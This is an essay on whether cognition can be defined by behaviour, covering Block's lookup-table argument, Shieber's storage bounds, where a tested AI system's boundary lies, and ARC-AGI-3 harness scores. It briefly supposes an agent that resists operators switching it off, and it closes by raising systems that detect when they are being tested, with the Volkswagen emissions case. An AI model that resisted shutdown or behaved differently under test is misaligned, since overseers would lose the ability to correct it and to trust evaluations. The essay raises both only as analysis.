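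A defender could accept this result and say that cognition comes in degrees. Bone has very little because it controls one variable in one way, while a person controls a great many. This is reasonable, but the definition doesn't provide a scale for deciding whether the mallow or *E. coli* is more cognitive. The mallow apparently retains a direction for days, while *E. coli* compares concentrations only seconds apart but corrects its course far more often. Listing what each can do would be more informative, and a ranking would add little to that list.

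The other option is to restrict cognition to living things, as Keijzer (2020) does in *Demarcating cognition*. He does this because he thinks intuitions about minds have too much influence on what cognitive scientists study, not to limit how many systems qualify. If someone finds something like memory in a bacterium, a sceptic can say that it isn't *really* memory, and the finding then teaches us nothing about memory. Geologists once found it absurd that continents could move. They changed their minds because "continent" referred to certain large masses of land, so evidence about those masses could show that earlier assumptions were wrong.

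Keijzer wants to tie cognition to material things in the same way. People are the central case, and they are living bodies made of the same basic ingredients as every other organism, so he proposes living systems as the domain. More precisely, the domain is the structures, processes and events by which an organism keeps its metabolism going, for which he coins the term "cobolism". This domain includes bacteria, plants, fungi, and even the cells that start new blood vessels. It would exclude oil drops but probably include living bone.

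### What this costs anyone who tests machines

Keijzer prefers to suspend judgement about whether AI systems are cognitive, though he does not rule out that machines can be. Developers build AI systems to fit the human intuitions about intelligence that he wants to set aside, and the systems work very differently from organisms. If we counted them as cognitive now, we would be assuming that these differences don't matter. For instance, a critic could cite a heat-seeking missile as a counterexample to the theory that cognition depends on metabolism, when it is still an open question whether the missile is an example of cognition.

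This is a sensible policy for biologists, but under it a behavioural test can show very little about a machine. Suppose an AI agent and a crow learn the same new puzzle equally quickly, and both adjust when the experimenter changes the rules. The crow's performance is evidence about cognition because the crow is already in the domain, but the agent's is not, however well it scores. Whether the agent is cognitive can't be settled until biologists learn more about organisms. If they found that cognition depends only on broad patterns of control, machines might qualify, but if it depends on the details of metabolism, they would not.

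Brancazio and Meyer's criterion would not require the wait, since an observer could in principle check whether a machine's behaviour serves its own needs. But under this criterion, an agent that solved puzzles and also defended the computers it ran on would have a better claim to be cognitive than one that solved the same puzzles and let its operators switch it off. This is an odd result, because defending those computers has little to do with what the puzzles were designed to measure.

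### Doing without a definition

Searching for the right boundary may be a mistake, as Colin Allen argued in *On (not) defining cognition* (2017). Keijzer quotes his complaint about people who insist on "stipulating what we are studying before we study it". Allen thinks "cognition" is too general a term to be worth defining, compared with more specific capacities, and that people often use definitions to exclude cases they don't want to count. Scientists still have much to learn about how different organisms process information, and he expects their discoveries to make the philosophers' criteria redundant.

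A critic might reply that scientists need to know what they are studying. Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, discusses the "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all cognitive things, and only cognitive things, meet. People want such a mark to pick out the right systems, show which research traditions are worth pursuing, and help decide which disciplines belong to cognitive science. Facchin argues that nobody can supply one at present.

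Everyday intuition doesn't help define cognition, because people disagree too much. In a survey published in 2005, 44% of Swiss respondents thought that robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they were not. Scientists disagree too. Some take cognition to be independent of the environment in an important sense and others take it to depend essentially on the environment, so their views can't all be partly right. A definition that counted a system as cognitive if it met any one of the rival criteria would avoid the contradiction, but it would give scientists no guidance beyond carrying on as they were.

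Facchin argues that researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence, so evidence may not decide between the definitions as it has in physics. One group can describe a brain state as a representation while another describes the same state as only a link in a causal chain. Researchers within a single tradition disagree too. Two teams that both regard cognition as a way of minimising surprise have proposed different marks of cognition, only one of which would include nearly all living things.

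This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have discovered that cognition is the control of behaviour change, but a weaker one against someone who adopts that definition for a purpose, such as comparing bacteria with machines. Facchin rejects stipulated definitions because they can't tell us what cognition is. Someone who only wants a useful category can accept this limit, as long as she doesn't use her definition to argue that Adams is wrong about plants.

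Akagi uses his own definition of cognition to describe the disagreement, and illustrates the method with the word "brave". Suppose everyone agrees that a brave act is dangerous and admirable, and that skydiving is dangerous. Marilyn, an older woman, goes skydiving. Her friend admires this and calls it brave, but her son thinks it is irresponsible, not brave. The friend and son share an analysis of bravery but disagree about what is admirable. In Akagi's analysis of cognition, people can interpret the terms "belonging to an agent", "sensitivity to circumstances" and "behaviour" differently. So two scientists could agree about everything the mallow does and still disagree about whether it is cognitive, because only one of them regards a plant as an agent.

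In *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, Gough (2023) says that definitions of cognition can summarise what a field has found, point out which phenomena are interesting and why, and help people in different disciplines work together. Definitions that are very precise or that take sides serve these purposes badly. A biologist may be astonished by what bacteria can do and still have reasons not to call it cognition, so withholding the word does not belittle them. If she explains how their sensing and movement arose, calling these abilities "cognitive" explains nothing further.

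The dispute about pea seedlings shows that little may depend on the definition. Lee observes that learning whether plants are truly cognitive wouldn't tell us whether peas can associate a fan with light. Similarly, he notes, biologists can describe in detail how a virus resembles a living cell without settling whether it is alive. He recommends a "piecemeal approach" of investigating which capacities a system has and how similar the processes behind them are to those in animals.

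Lee considers the objection that this changes the subject. It does, to some extent, because it takes a list of capacities for granted without saying what makes them cognitive. He answers that knowing how plants do and do not resemble animals is at least one way of knowing what is cognitive about them. It may be the only way, if cognition has no essence.

### Asking about named capacities instead

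For AI, the piecemeal approach replaces "is it cognitive?" with questions such as whether an agent can learn a rule from a few examples, drop it when it stops working, or use it in a game that looks quite different. The same agent may be able to do some of these things and not others. These questions are also more useful than a general verdict to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent for a particular job.

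Behavioural criteria do much better here, at least for capacities that psychologists already define by a pattern of behaviour and its cause. To test whether an agent can reverse what it has learned, an experimenter can reward it for choosing red tiles, switch the reward to blue ones without warning, and count how many moves the agent takes to change. If it changes quickly, over many games and with other colours, it has the capacity. Adams could still deny that this is real learning, but the experimenter would have an answer to the original question. The experiment does have to be a good one, since results can easily fail to hold up with a larger sample and a blinded analysis, as happened with the pea seedlings.

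Words like "planning" are harder. Suppose two chess programs choose the same moves, but one searches through thousands of possible continuations and the other picks a move without searching. If planning means reaching goals that take several steps, and adjusting when something blocks the way, then both programs plan, and their behaviour is enough to show it. If it means working through the steps in advance, perhaps only the first does. The dispute about cognition thus returns as a dispute about planning, but it is easier to handle in this form because people can say which meaning they intend and then look for evidence of it.

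## Whether two systems can behave alike and differ in cognition

Two chess programs that choose the same moves by different means might still choose different moves in a position nobody has tried. A harder case for the behaviour-control view would be two systems that respond alike in every situation a tester could arrange, although only one seems to think. If such a pair is possible, cognition can't consist only in a system's outward behaviour.

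The best-known argument that two systems can behave alike and differ in cognition comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

### Block's argument

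Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so he replaces their verdict with a definition, which he then argues against.

1. If only behaviour matters, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it.
2. People could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
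3. A huge team could therefore, in principle, list every hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
4. A very simple machine could use the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on.
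5. This machine has the capacity described in the definition, but it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

It follows that the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its replies matters too.

The disagreement is mostly about the last premise. Block supports it by arguing that if the machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it and put it on the list. He also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

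Block's argument excludes one kind of process but does not require any particular kind. He imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Buckner, by contrast, hopes to find a single process behind cognition.

### Ten trials and 1,023 rows

Block's machine talks, but the same construction works for learning. Suppose a device faces two levers for ten trials. A tone starts each trial, the device presses a lever, and the press succeeds or fails. The device keeps a score for each lever, starting at zero. It adds one to a lever's score after a success and subtracts one after a failure. It presses the lever with the higher score, or the left one if the scores are equal.

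Nothing here happens by chance, so the outcomes so far determine the next press. Before trial $t$ there have been $t-1$ outcomes, which makes $2^{t-1}$ possible histories. Over ten trials the number of histories is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023.$$

Someone could run the device through all of them, write down what it does each time, and build a second device that only looks up the answer. The first seven rows of its table would be these:

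| Outcomes so far | Next press |
|---|---|
| None | Left |
| Success | Left |
| Failure | Right |
| Success, success | Left |
| Success, failure | Left |
| Failure, success | Right |
| Failure, failure | Left |

The rows don't need to list earlier presses, because the outcomes already determine them. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, shortens Block's conversation table in the same way, by leaving out the machine's own replies.

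Now suppose that pressing the left lever is rewarded for three trials, and after that only pressing the right one is. Both devices press left through the seventh trial and right from the eighth. Both would have kept pressing left if it had still been rewarded. This is controlled change, because the same tone leads to a different press once the old one stops working. (Each device follows one fixed rule over all ten trials, but so does every learner if it is observed for long enough.) On the behaviour-control view, therefore, either both devices are cognitive or neither is.

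Someone who thinks that only the first device learns has to reject the view. But intuitions about this pair are likely to be weak, since keeping two scores is not much of a mental achievement. A rat that chooses between two levers thirty times is a better example. If its choices depended only on its past successes and failures, a table listing its choice after each possible history would have $2^{30}-1$ rows, or about a billion. At one bit per row, the table would take up 134 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Nobody could fill it in, because nobody can return a rat to its original state and try another history. The rat also responds to much besides levers, but within this task, a phone with the completed table would make the same choices as the rat.

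### A table too big to exist

Tables for conversation are another matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of strings of 100 words is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

The observable universe contains something like $10^{80}$ atoms. Even without the gibberish, there are far more possible 100-word strings than that. If each word of ordinary English carries about five bits of information, a common estimate, there are about $2^{500}$, or $3 \times 10^{150}$, typical passages of 100 words. Block suggests restricting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified version with 850 words, but that leaves $10^{293}$ strings.

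Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible. A claim about what intelligence is covers every possible case, so a counterexample refutes it even if no one could build the machine. McDermott reports a reply by the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot, who read Turing as claiming only that a machine that does well in his test does in fact think. On that reading, an imaginary table has no bearing on his claim. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* adds that some of Turing's remarks in a 1952 broadcast suggest a reply to such machines based on the practical limits of storage.

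If Copeland and Proudfoot are right about Turing, his claim was evidential, and a table that could pass his test doesn't threaten it because the table would be too large to build. The constitutive claim, that cognition is nothing but the control of behaviour change, can't be defended this way. The ten-trial table would fit on about twenty sheets of paper, and someone could make it in an afternoon, so anyone who holds the constitutive claim has to decide whether that table has cognition.

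### Longer tests

A tester can distinguish any given table from the scoring device by running more trials than the table covers. On an eleventh trial, the scoring device uses its scores as usual, but the table has no row for that history. A defender might therefore say that the two devices don't really behave alike, and that a cognitive system must be able to keep responding indefinitely.

Block replies that no human being could pass a conversation test that lasted five hundred years either. The obvious answer is that people could carry on if they had unlimited memory and did not die, but Block treats this as a surrender to psychologism, because it appeals to a mechanism inside people and what it would do if other parts were better. The scoring device has the same problem, since its counters will eventually run out of room. Someone must know how each device works to call that a mere breakdown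 but the end of the table a real limit.

Longer tests are much more useful as evidence, because each extra trial requires one more press from the tester but doubles the size of the table. For a hundred trials, the table would have over $10^{30}$ rows, while the scoring device would need sixteen bits for its two scores, plus the rule for using them. A system that still does well after a hundred unpredictable trials is almost certainly not using a full table.

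### What a tester can infer from size

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) turns this into a precise argument. He accepts that Block is right about what is logically possible, but he thinks behaviour can still show that a machine has not memorised its answers, if the tester accepts a tiny chance of error and a generous assumption about physics. He models the test on the interactive proof, a computer science method for checking a claim by asking random questions that a false claimant would probably get wrong.

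The argument begins with sampling. Suppose a machine would reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. The tester picks $k$ conversations at random and passes the machine if it does well in at least three quarters of them. The chance that the machine passes by luck is less than

$$e^{-k/16}.$$

That chance is about 1 in 500 with 100 conversations and about 1 in $10^{27}$ with 1,000. A pass is therefore very strong evidence about conversations the tester never tried.

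The next step connects those untried conversations with storage. At five bits a word, a table that covers conversations of $n$ words needs about $2^{5n}$ entries, so a machine with room for $S$ bits can cover at most about

$$n = \frac{\log_2 S}{5}$$

words. Shieber puts a ceiling of $10^{200}$ bits on the storage capacity of the whole universe, which gives about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Because the formula uses a logarithm, large errors in the ceiling matter little. If the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

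In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also allows for the time signals take to cross the machine. A bigger store holds more conversations, but its contents are further away, and signals cannot travel faster than light to reach them.

| Storage | Longest test the machine could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring the time to fetch a reply | 37 seconds |
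| One bit in the smallest volume that could hold one, allowing for that time | 27 seconds |
| The same, with a stricter physical limit based on surface area | 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

All of this depends on asking questions that the machine's makers could not predict. Suppose the experimenter in the lever task rewards the same lever throughout each run, the left in some runs and the right in others. Then a table of 19 rows is enough for a perfect imitation. Shieber makes the same point about "cooked" demonstrations, in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine can handle. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't tell whether the questions were chosen this way, so the proof convinces only a person who knows how they were chosen. The same worry arises when test questions may have been in a language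 model's training data.

### What passing in a small system shows

A small system that passes a long, unpredictable test must have compressed the task. McDermott notes that Dowe and Hajek proposed making such compression a requirement of the Turing test. In the lever task, only each lever's balance of successes and failures matters, and the scoring device exploits this regularity to do the same job as the enormous table.

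However, compression alone is weak evidence of thought. A device that repeats a successful lever press and otherwise switches levers needs to store only one bit, and it can run indefinitely. It perfectly compresses a very large table, but few people would credit it with thought. Ruling out the table makes a better explanation of the system's success more likely, but doesn't show which explanation is right. Shieber likewise presents his argument as defeating Block's objection, not as proving that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence.

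Block also suspects that a fairly small machine could fool people. People misread questions, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to match them might combine a modest table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s, which picked out words such as "father" and returned a stock question about them. This machine is a more practical worry than one with the full table, because it is physically possible. The remedy is a test that people pass because they have the ability in question, and that varies enough for stock replies to fail.

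### Whether a size limit looks inside

The size limit could be added to the definition, so that a system counts as cognitive if it controls changes in its behaviour without an enormous store. Block discusses a similar amendment, which he credits to Daniel Dennett, requiring a system to avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replies that anyone who adopts this requirement has accepted psychologism, because the requirement is a condition on internal processing.

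A defender could point out that an observer can measure a machine's size without opening it. But size is not behaviour, and it matters here only because it limits what the machine could be storing. If the verdict takes size into account, two systems with identical responses could receive different verdicts, which the behaviour-control view rules out.

The amended definition also has trouble with the cases it was meant to settle. The ten-trial table is small enough to pass any reasonable limit. If the definition instead excludes every method whose demands grow exponentially, it may exclude people, since human thinking might also depend on methods that work only for short problems. Block adds that the limit would not exclude other strange machines, such as a robot that works out your replies from a complete theory of your psychology. He says this robot is arguably not intelligent, but he later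 told Shieber that this claim went too far, and the robot does seem much harder to dismiss than the table.

Shieber can concede most of this, since he uses the size limit to show that behaviour is good evidence about the process. This evidential claim can depend on outside information about physics or the machine, just as a doctor making a diagnosis may rely on knowing which diseases are common in the area. The constitutive claim can't depend on such information, because behaviour alone would then not be enough to determine cognition.

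### Crediting whoever compiled the table

Block says, roughly, that all the intelligence his machine shows belongs to the people who wrote the list. He compares the machine to a two-way radio that gives sensible replies because a sensible person is at the other end. But the programmers, unlike the person at the other end of a radio, never hear the questions, and may have died before the conversation begins.

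This difference matters more for learning than for conversation. The person who compiled the ten-trial table worked out what to do if the levers switched after the third trial, but doesn't know when they have switched. The system of paper and lever-pressing machinery is what adjusts to this particular switch. If cognition is the control of behaviour change, it is hard to see why we should credit it to someone who was absent when the control took place.

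Crediting the table's compiler appeals to the system's history, which, like its mechanism, is not part of its present policy. Two identical tables would then differ in cognition if a person had written one and a freak accident had produced the other. Block considers the accidental table and says it would be just as unintelligent as the written one, because its processing would be just as simple. Crediting the compiler therefore abandons the constitutive claim but preserves an evidential one, since a table full of apt responses is excellent evidence that something capable produced it.

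### Accepting that the table is cognitive

To keep the constitutive claim intact, one must reply that the table has cognition. McDermott argues that nobody is entitled to dismiss this reply out of hand. Suppose scientists produce a program that models a human mind. A programmer could then generate the table automatically by applying rules that transform one program into another with the same outputs. The table would be an "optimized" version of the original with a shorter lifespan. McDermott concludes that anyone who grants mental states to the original should also grant them to the table. He thinks people mistakenly compare a person with the trivial lookup procedure rather than with the table as a whole.

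A gradual version of this argument works for the levers. We could replace the scoring device's last decision with a list of 512 stored presses and leave the rest alone, then do the same for the ninth trial, and so on back to the first. No step changes how the device would behave, and none seems to be the one at which learning disappears.

An opponent can answer that learning fades out gradually, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any single hair making him bald. She can also deny that a transformation that preserves outputs must preserve everything that matters. A printed multiplication table, for example, gives the right products without multiplying. Role functionalists have a particular reason to resist McDermott's conclusion, because moving along the branches of a table need not reproduce the relations among a person's beliefs and desires.

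Defenders of the behaviour-control view can easily accept the small table as cognitive, because they already accept the homeostat, which also relies on stored settings. Block's machine is harder to accept, because so many people find it obvious that the machine doesn't think. A defender can reasonably reply that we have no experience of anything remotely like it and shouldn't trust our reactions. But if the machine counts as cognitive, the word no longer distinguishes a system that works something out from one that retrieves it, and many people wanted the word to make that distinction.

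### Inferring a process from behaviour

In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) defend the use of behavioural evidence to attribute consciousness, rather than cognition in general. They oppose the view that an AI system must be shown to carry out the same computations as a conscious being before anyone may call it conscious. They instead propose a "behavioral inference principle", under which one attributes consciousness to a system if doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour. Scientists, they point out, have never read computations directly off a human brain, and have inferred them largely from behaviour.

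Palminteri and Wu reply to Block that science is concerned with what is physically possible. They say that a machine which had memorised every response would need infinite memory and take infinitely long to answer, so people could detect it by its slowness. This overstates the case, because Block's list is finite, and if the programmers arrange it as a branching tree, the machine only has to follow one branch at each remark. Shieber's calculation is a better basis for their reply, because it shows how little a memorising machine could cover even if it used the whole universe for storage.

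Their principle would not support the behaviour-control view anyway, because they treat consciousness as a hidden process that explains behaviour. They distinguish their principle from "behavioral equivalence", which takes similar behaviour as sufficient without any theory of what produces it. Block could agree that behaviour is usually good evidence of the process behind it, since he denies only that it is conclusive in every possible case.

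Palminteri and Wu express the inference with Bayes' rule, where $C$ is the hidden process and $B$ the behaviour:

$$P(C \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(B)}.$$

For example, suppose someone gives a machine a 1% chance of having $C$ before talking to it, and thinks that a machine with $C$ would converse fluently 90% of the time. If only one machine in a thousand without $C$ could converse fluently, fluent conversation raises the probability from 1% to about 90%. If half of the machines without $C$ could, it raises the probability to less than 2%. These invented numbers show why Palminteri and Wu think that fluent conversation has become weaker evidence as language models have spread. The models may also reproduce the usual signs of consciousness simply because developers train them on human language. Palminteri and Wu judge that current language models are very likely not conscious, partly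 because they can take on any number of characters on request and begin each new interaction afresh.

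## What counts as the system, and as its behaviour, when an AI is tested

Whether a language model begins each interaction afresh depends on what one counts as the model. The trained weights are the same at the start of every conversation, but a product that saves notes about its user and loads them next time starts in a different state. Experimenters seldom disagree about what counts as the rat, because its body has a clear boundary, but anyone who tests an AI has to choose what to include in the system. That choice affects whether the system's behaviour changes and what controls the change.

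### Four possible boundaries

The narrowest candidate is the weights, together with the program that runs them. The program takes in a text $c$ and gives a probability for each possible next word $y$:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The input here is the whole text, including everything said earlier in the conversation. The same text gives the same probabilities every time, so this system responds to inputs but its responses never change unless $\theta$ does. During training, a separate program changes $\theta$ by comparing the model's output with a target and moving each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. That is controlled change, but the controller is outside the boundary. (The model still learns in De Houwer and Hughes's sense, since regularities in the data cause the change.)

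A wider boundary includes the current context, which is the text the model is working from. The input is then only the newest message. Suppose a user writes "3 gives 7, 5 gives 11" and asks what 10 gives. A capable model will answer 21. If the examples had been "3 gives 6, 5 gives 10", it would answer 20. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged. If the user says that 21 is wrong and the model finds a better rule, the correction also comes from inside the boundary, though it is lost when the conversation ends.

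The system being tested could also include the harness. A harness can save a note and put it back into the model's context a week later, so a change in behaviour can outlast the conversation that produced it. Control of that change is shared, because the model may choose what to write, but the harness's programmers decided how much the harness can keep.

The widest candidate for the system includes the developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7%. Each score comes from a different model, so the behaviour that changed was that of the company, which trains models, studies their failures and trains new ones. People do much of the studying and adjusting, so finding cognition in this system would be unsurprising and would reveal little about the machine.

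### One model and two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize published Astra's best scores with two harnesses on the same Semi-Private games from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must discover each game's rules and goal by playing. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary ("compaction").

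ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning generally helped in the Standard harness and made little difference in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. This is a little puzzling, because with reasoning turned off there should be hardly any to preserve. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses may explain most of the gap, but ARC Prize's figures don't separate the effects.

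OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that helps show why memory matters so much. In July, the official harness let GPT-5.6 Sol see its past moves and some brief notes after each move, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

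The 62.7% score belongs to Astra with its visible notes, and the 99.9% score to Astra with its preserved reasoning and summaries. The weights were the same in both tests, so they alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation. ARC Prize answered, as The Decoder reports, that it uses one standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. But the Standard harness also tests a combined system, one with a poorer memory, rather than the bare model.

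It is also unclear which harness is closer to the conditions under which people played. The participants had no scratch pad, whereas both harnesses keep some kind of written record. But the participants could remember what they had been thinking on earlier moves.

Comparisons between models do need a common harness. TNW notes that many reports, its own included, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. Even with all the figures available, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between model and harness. The richer memory multiplied Sol's score by 2.9 and Astra's by only 1.6, but it added 25 percentage points to Sol's and 37 to Astra's. (The two tests used different sets of games, and Astra had almost reached the maximum, so the comparison is rough anyway.)

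A newer result has the same problem. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that a later version of Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and that ARC Prize had confirmed this. TecStudio does not name the harness, so it is unclear which earlier scores to compare the new one with.

### Knowledge in the harness

Besides memory, a harness can contain people's knowledge of the task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a "Human Intelligence Harness", into which ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could. This harness scored 95.3% on the public demonstration games. OpenClaw, another harness with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2% on the same set. If people write what they know about the games into the software, they deserve much of the credit for the result, as with the people who compiled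 Block's list of conversations.

Testing on games that the harness's designers have never seen is a good way to check whether a score comes from puzzle knowledge in the harness. ARC Prize tested Astra on games outside the public set, and preserved reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no information about puzzles, so the 99.9% is hard to attribute to such knowledge. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, but that claim calls for more caution. The same model scored 30.16% in the official test that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports, and the gap could come from better memory, from tools, or from choices that suit these particular games.

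In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then others to fight and to predict the patrols' routes. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. That is fair, but Astra wrote these tools in response to the game, so they are more like a shopping list the shopper wrote herself than one she was given.

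Changing the boundary of the system also changes its environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats the description of a game, the images an agent receives and the actions it may take as parts of the environment. If a tester leaves out the images, the agent faces a different environment even though the puzzle is the same. Two scores are comparable only if the tester has kept both the system and the environment fixed.

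### What Clark and Rupert would include

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Andy Clark, who with David Chalmers counted a notebook as part of a forgetful man's memory, thinks a cognitive system can grow and shrink. As Rupert (2019) explains in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Clark holds that people recruit whatever mix of resources will do a job acceptably with the least effort. Those resources can belong to the system while it uses them. By this standard, Astra's notes and its maze program could both be part of the system during a game.

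But Clark's system has a core, the organism, that does the recruiting. Astra recruits its notes in something like this sense, since it selects what to keep. Compaction happens because a conversation grows too long, whether or not the model would have started it. Clark's principle therefore fits the notes in the Standard harness better than the summaries in the Provider Adapter, even though Astra did far better with the summaries.

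Robert Rupert usually draws the boundary more tightly. Psychologists get consistent results when they study individual people and vary the materials around them, which would be hard to explain unless each person had a fairly stable cognitive system inside the skin. Rupert argues that this inner system can also explain how people use notebooks or rearrange Scrabble tiles. Treating the person and the tiles as one larger system adds nothing to the explanation, because we still need the inner system and how it interacts with the tiles to explain anything.

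Rupert's statistical test counts mechanisms as part of the same system if they regularly contribute together, in overlapping groups, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. When someone walks around an obstacle, for example, the mechanism that judges shape from shading rarely contributes without the one that detects edges. A mechanism that controls her legs may work without either, as when she crosses a familiar room in the dark.

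To apply the test, one estimates, for every group of mechanisms, how likely some of its members are to contribute given that the rest do. Even four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour give fifty such probabilities. One then ranks them, looks for a natural gap between the high and low values, and counts how often each mechanism appears above the gap. The mechanisms that often appear there make up the cognitive system.

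The test doesn't mention skin, so it could apply to an AI. Suppose a model carries out 1,000 varied tasks, using its notes in 900 of them and a maze program in three. Then

$$P(\text{notes} \mid \text{model}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{maze program} \mid \text{model}) = 0.003.$$

The notes would probably belong to the system, and the maze program would be a temporary aid. However, Rupert starts with a subject whose record we can examine, and with an AI it is unclear what the subject is. The same weights may run in thousands of copies, some with notes and some without. The notes may fall outside the system if we pool all the copies but belong to it if we consider only one product. Rupert also says that the test needs a subject with a fairly wide range of behaviour, so a record of puzzle games would be too narrow to settle the matter.

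### Goals that come from someone else

Even if the boundary is settled and the system inside it adjusts its own behaviour, a critic can still say that the control isn't really the system's own, because people gave it its goals. An article in Information Age makes a similar argument, but concludes that AI agents have no mental states and so can't be conscious. It treats having a mental state as a task that a being performs for a goal of its own. The article says that an AI agent may come up with surprising sub-goals, but that they mean nothing apart from the aim that people set, much as running past a defender is pointless unless one is trying to score. It says that living things can generate goals because their mental activity grew out of the processes that keep their bodies alive.

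In ARC-AGI-3, the agent works out for itself what wins a level. But it tries to win because of its training and instructions, so the objection still applies to the aim of winning.

One reply is that organisms didn't choose their basic goals either. Natural selection made hunger unpleasant, and if control required a controller to have chosen its own basic goals, no animal would control anything. This answers the complaint that an AI's goals came from elsewhere, but not the article's point about life, because hunger helps keep an animal alive, while Astra gains nothing by clearing a level.

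That difference is real, but it concerns who benefits from the control, not who exercises it. A sheepdog herds sheep for the farmer's benefit, with an urge that breeders gave it, but the dog still turns the flock. The article also concludes that whatever an AI agent does is really people acting indirectly, and that those people are responsible. They may well be, but people can be responsible for behaviour they didn't control, as a farmer may have to answer for a dog that bites a walker.

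### World models that begin with the body

Recent work on world models also links cognition to staying alive. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that animals acquire such models by continuously interacting with their surroundings. At a minimum, an animal needs to know its own internal condition so that it can regulate its body. Animals with more complex lives also need models of places, objects and other agents, and in people, language then builds on these models. AI developers mostly work in the opposite direction, starting with text and other data that someone else has selected. Their systems usually act only later, and for a much shorter time.

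Part of an animal's model exists before the animal has any experience. When researchers held a *C. elegans* worm still and recorded 109 of its fewer than 400 neurons, the activity kept passing through patterns associated with crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a largely built-in model of the worm's own movements that need not represent much of the outside world. In other animals, some of the brain activity that supports navigation also appears before they have explored anywhere, and moving around then matches this activity to real places. These findings slightly support the reply about borrowed goals, since the worm did not choose its repertoire.

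They also point out that an animal's nervous system helps to regulate conditions inside its body, such as blood sugar and temperature, while a puzzle-playing agent does no such regulation. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are perhaps the power supply and the temperature of the chips, which other machines and people look after.

But this argument is about how organisms come to have world models. It doesn't show that a system trained on text has none, or that it can't acquire one by acting. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 gathers its own experience, since it finds out what a move does only by making it. The system learns from these interactions during the game if we count the agent's context and notes as part of it, but not if we count only the weights.

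### Behaviour under test

The boundary also determines what counts as behaviour. Many models write out some reasoning before they act. If the system is the weights, all of this reasoning is output. But if the system is Astra inside the Provider Adapter, the reasoning passes from one step to the next within the system, and ARC Prize never sees it. A researcher who reads the reasoning is observing the system's behaviour in the first case and its internal workings in the second.

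Wherever the system's boundary is drawn, a test samples only a small part of its policy. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. TecStudio reports complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra, despite its perfect score, sometimes stopped during long tasks to ask odd questions or kept repeating itself without making progress. These complaints don't come from a controlled test, but they concern situations the games didn't sample.

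A more awkward problem arises if the system can tell when someone is testing it. Detecting a test doesn't require much intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes during it. The readings were accurate but a poor guide to how the cars behaved on the road.

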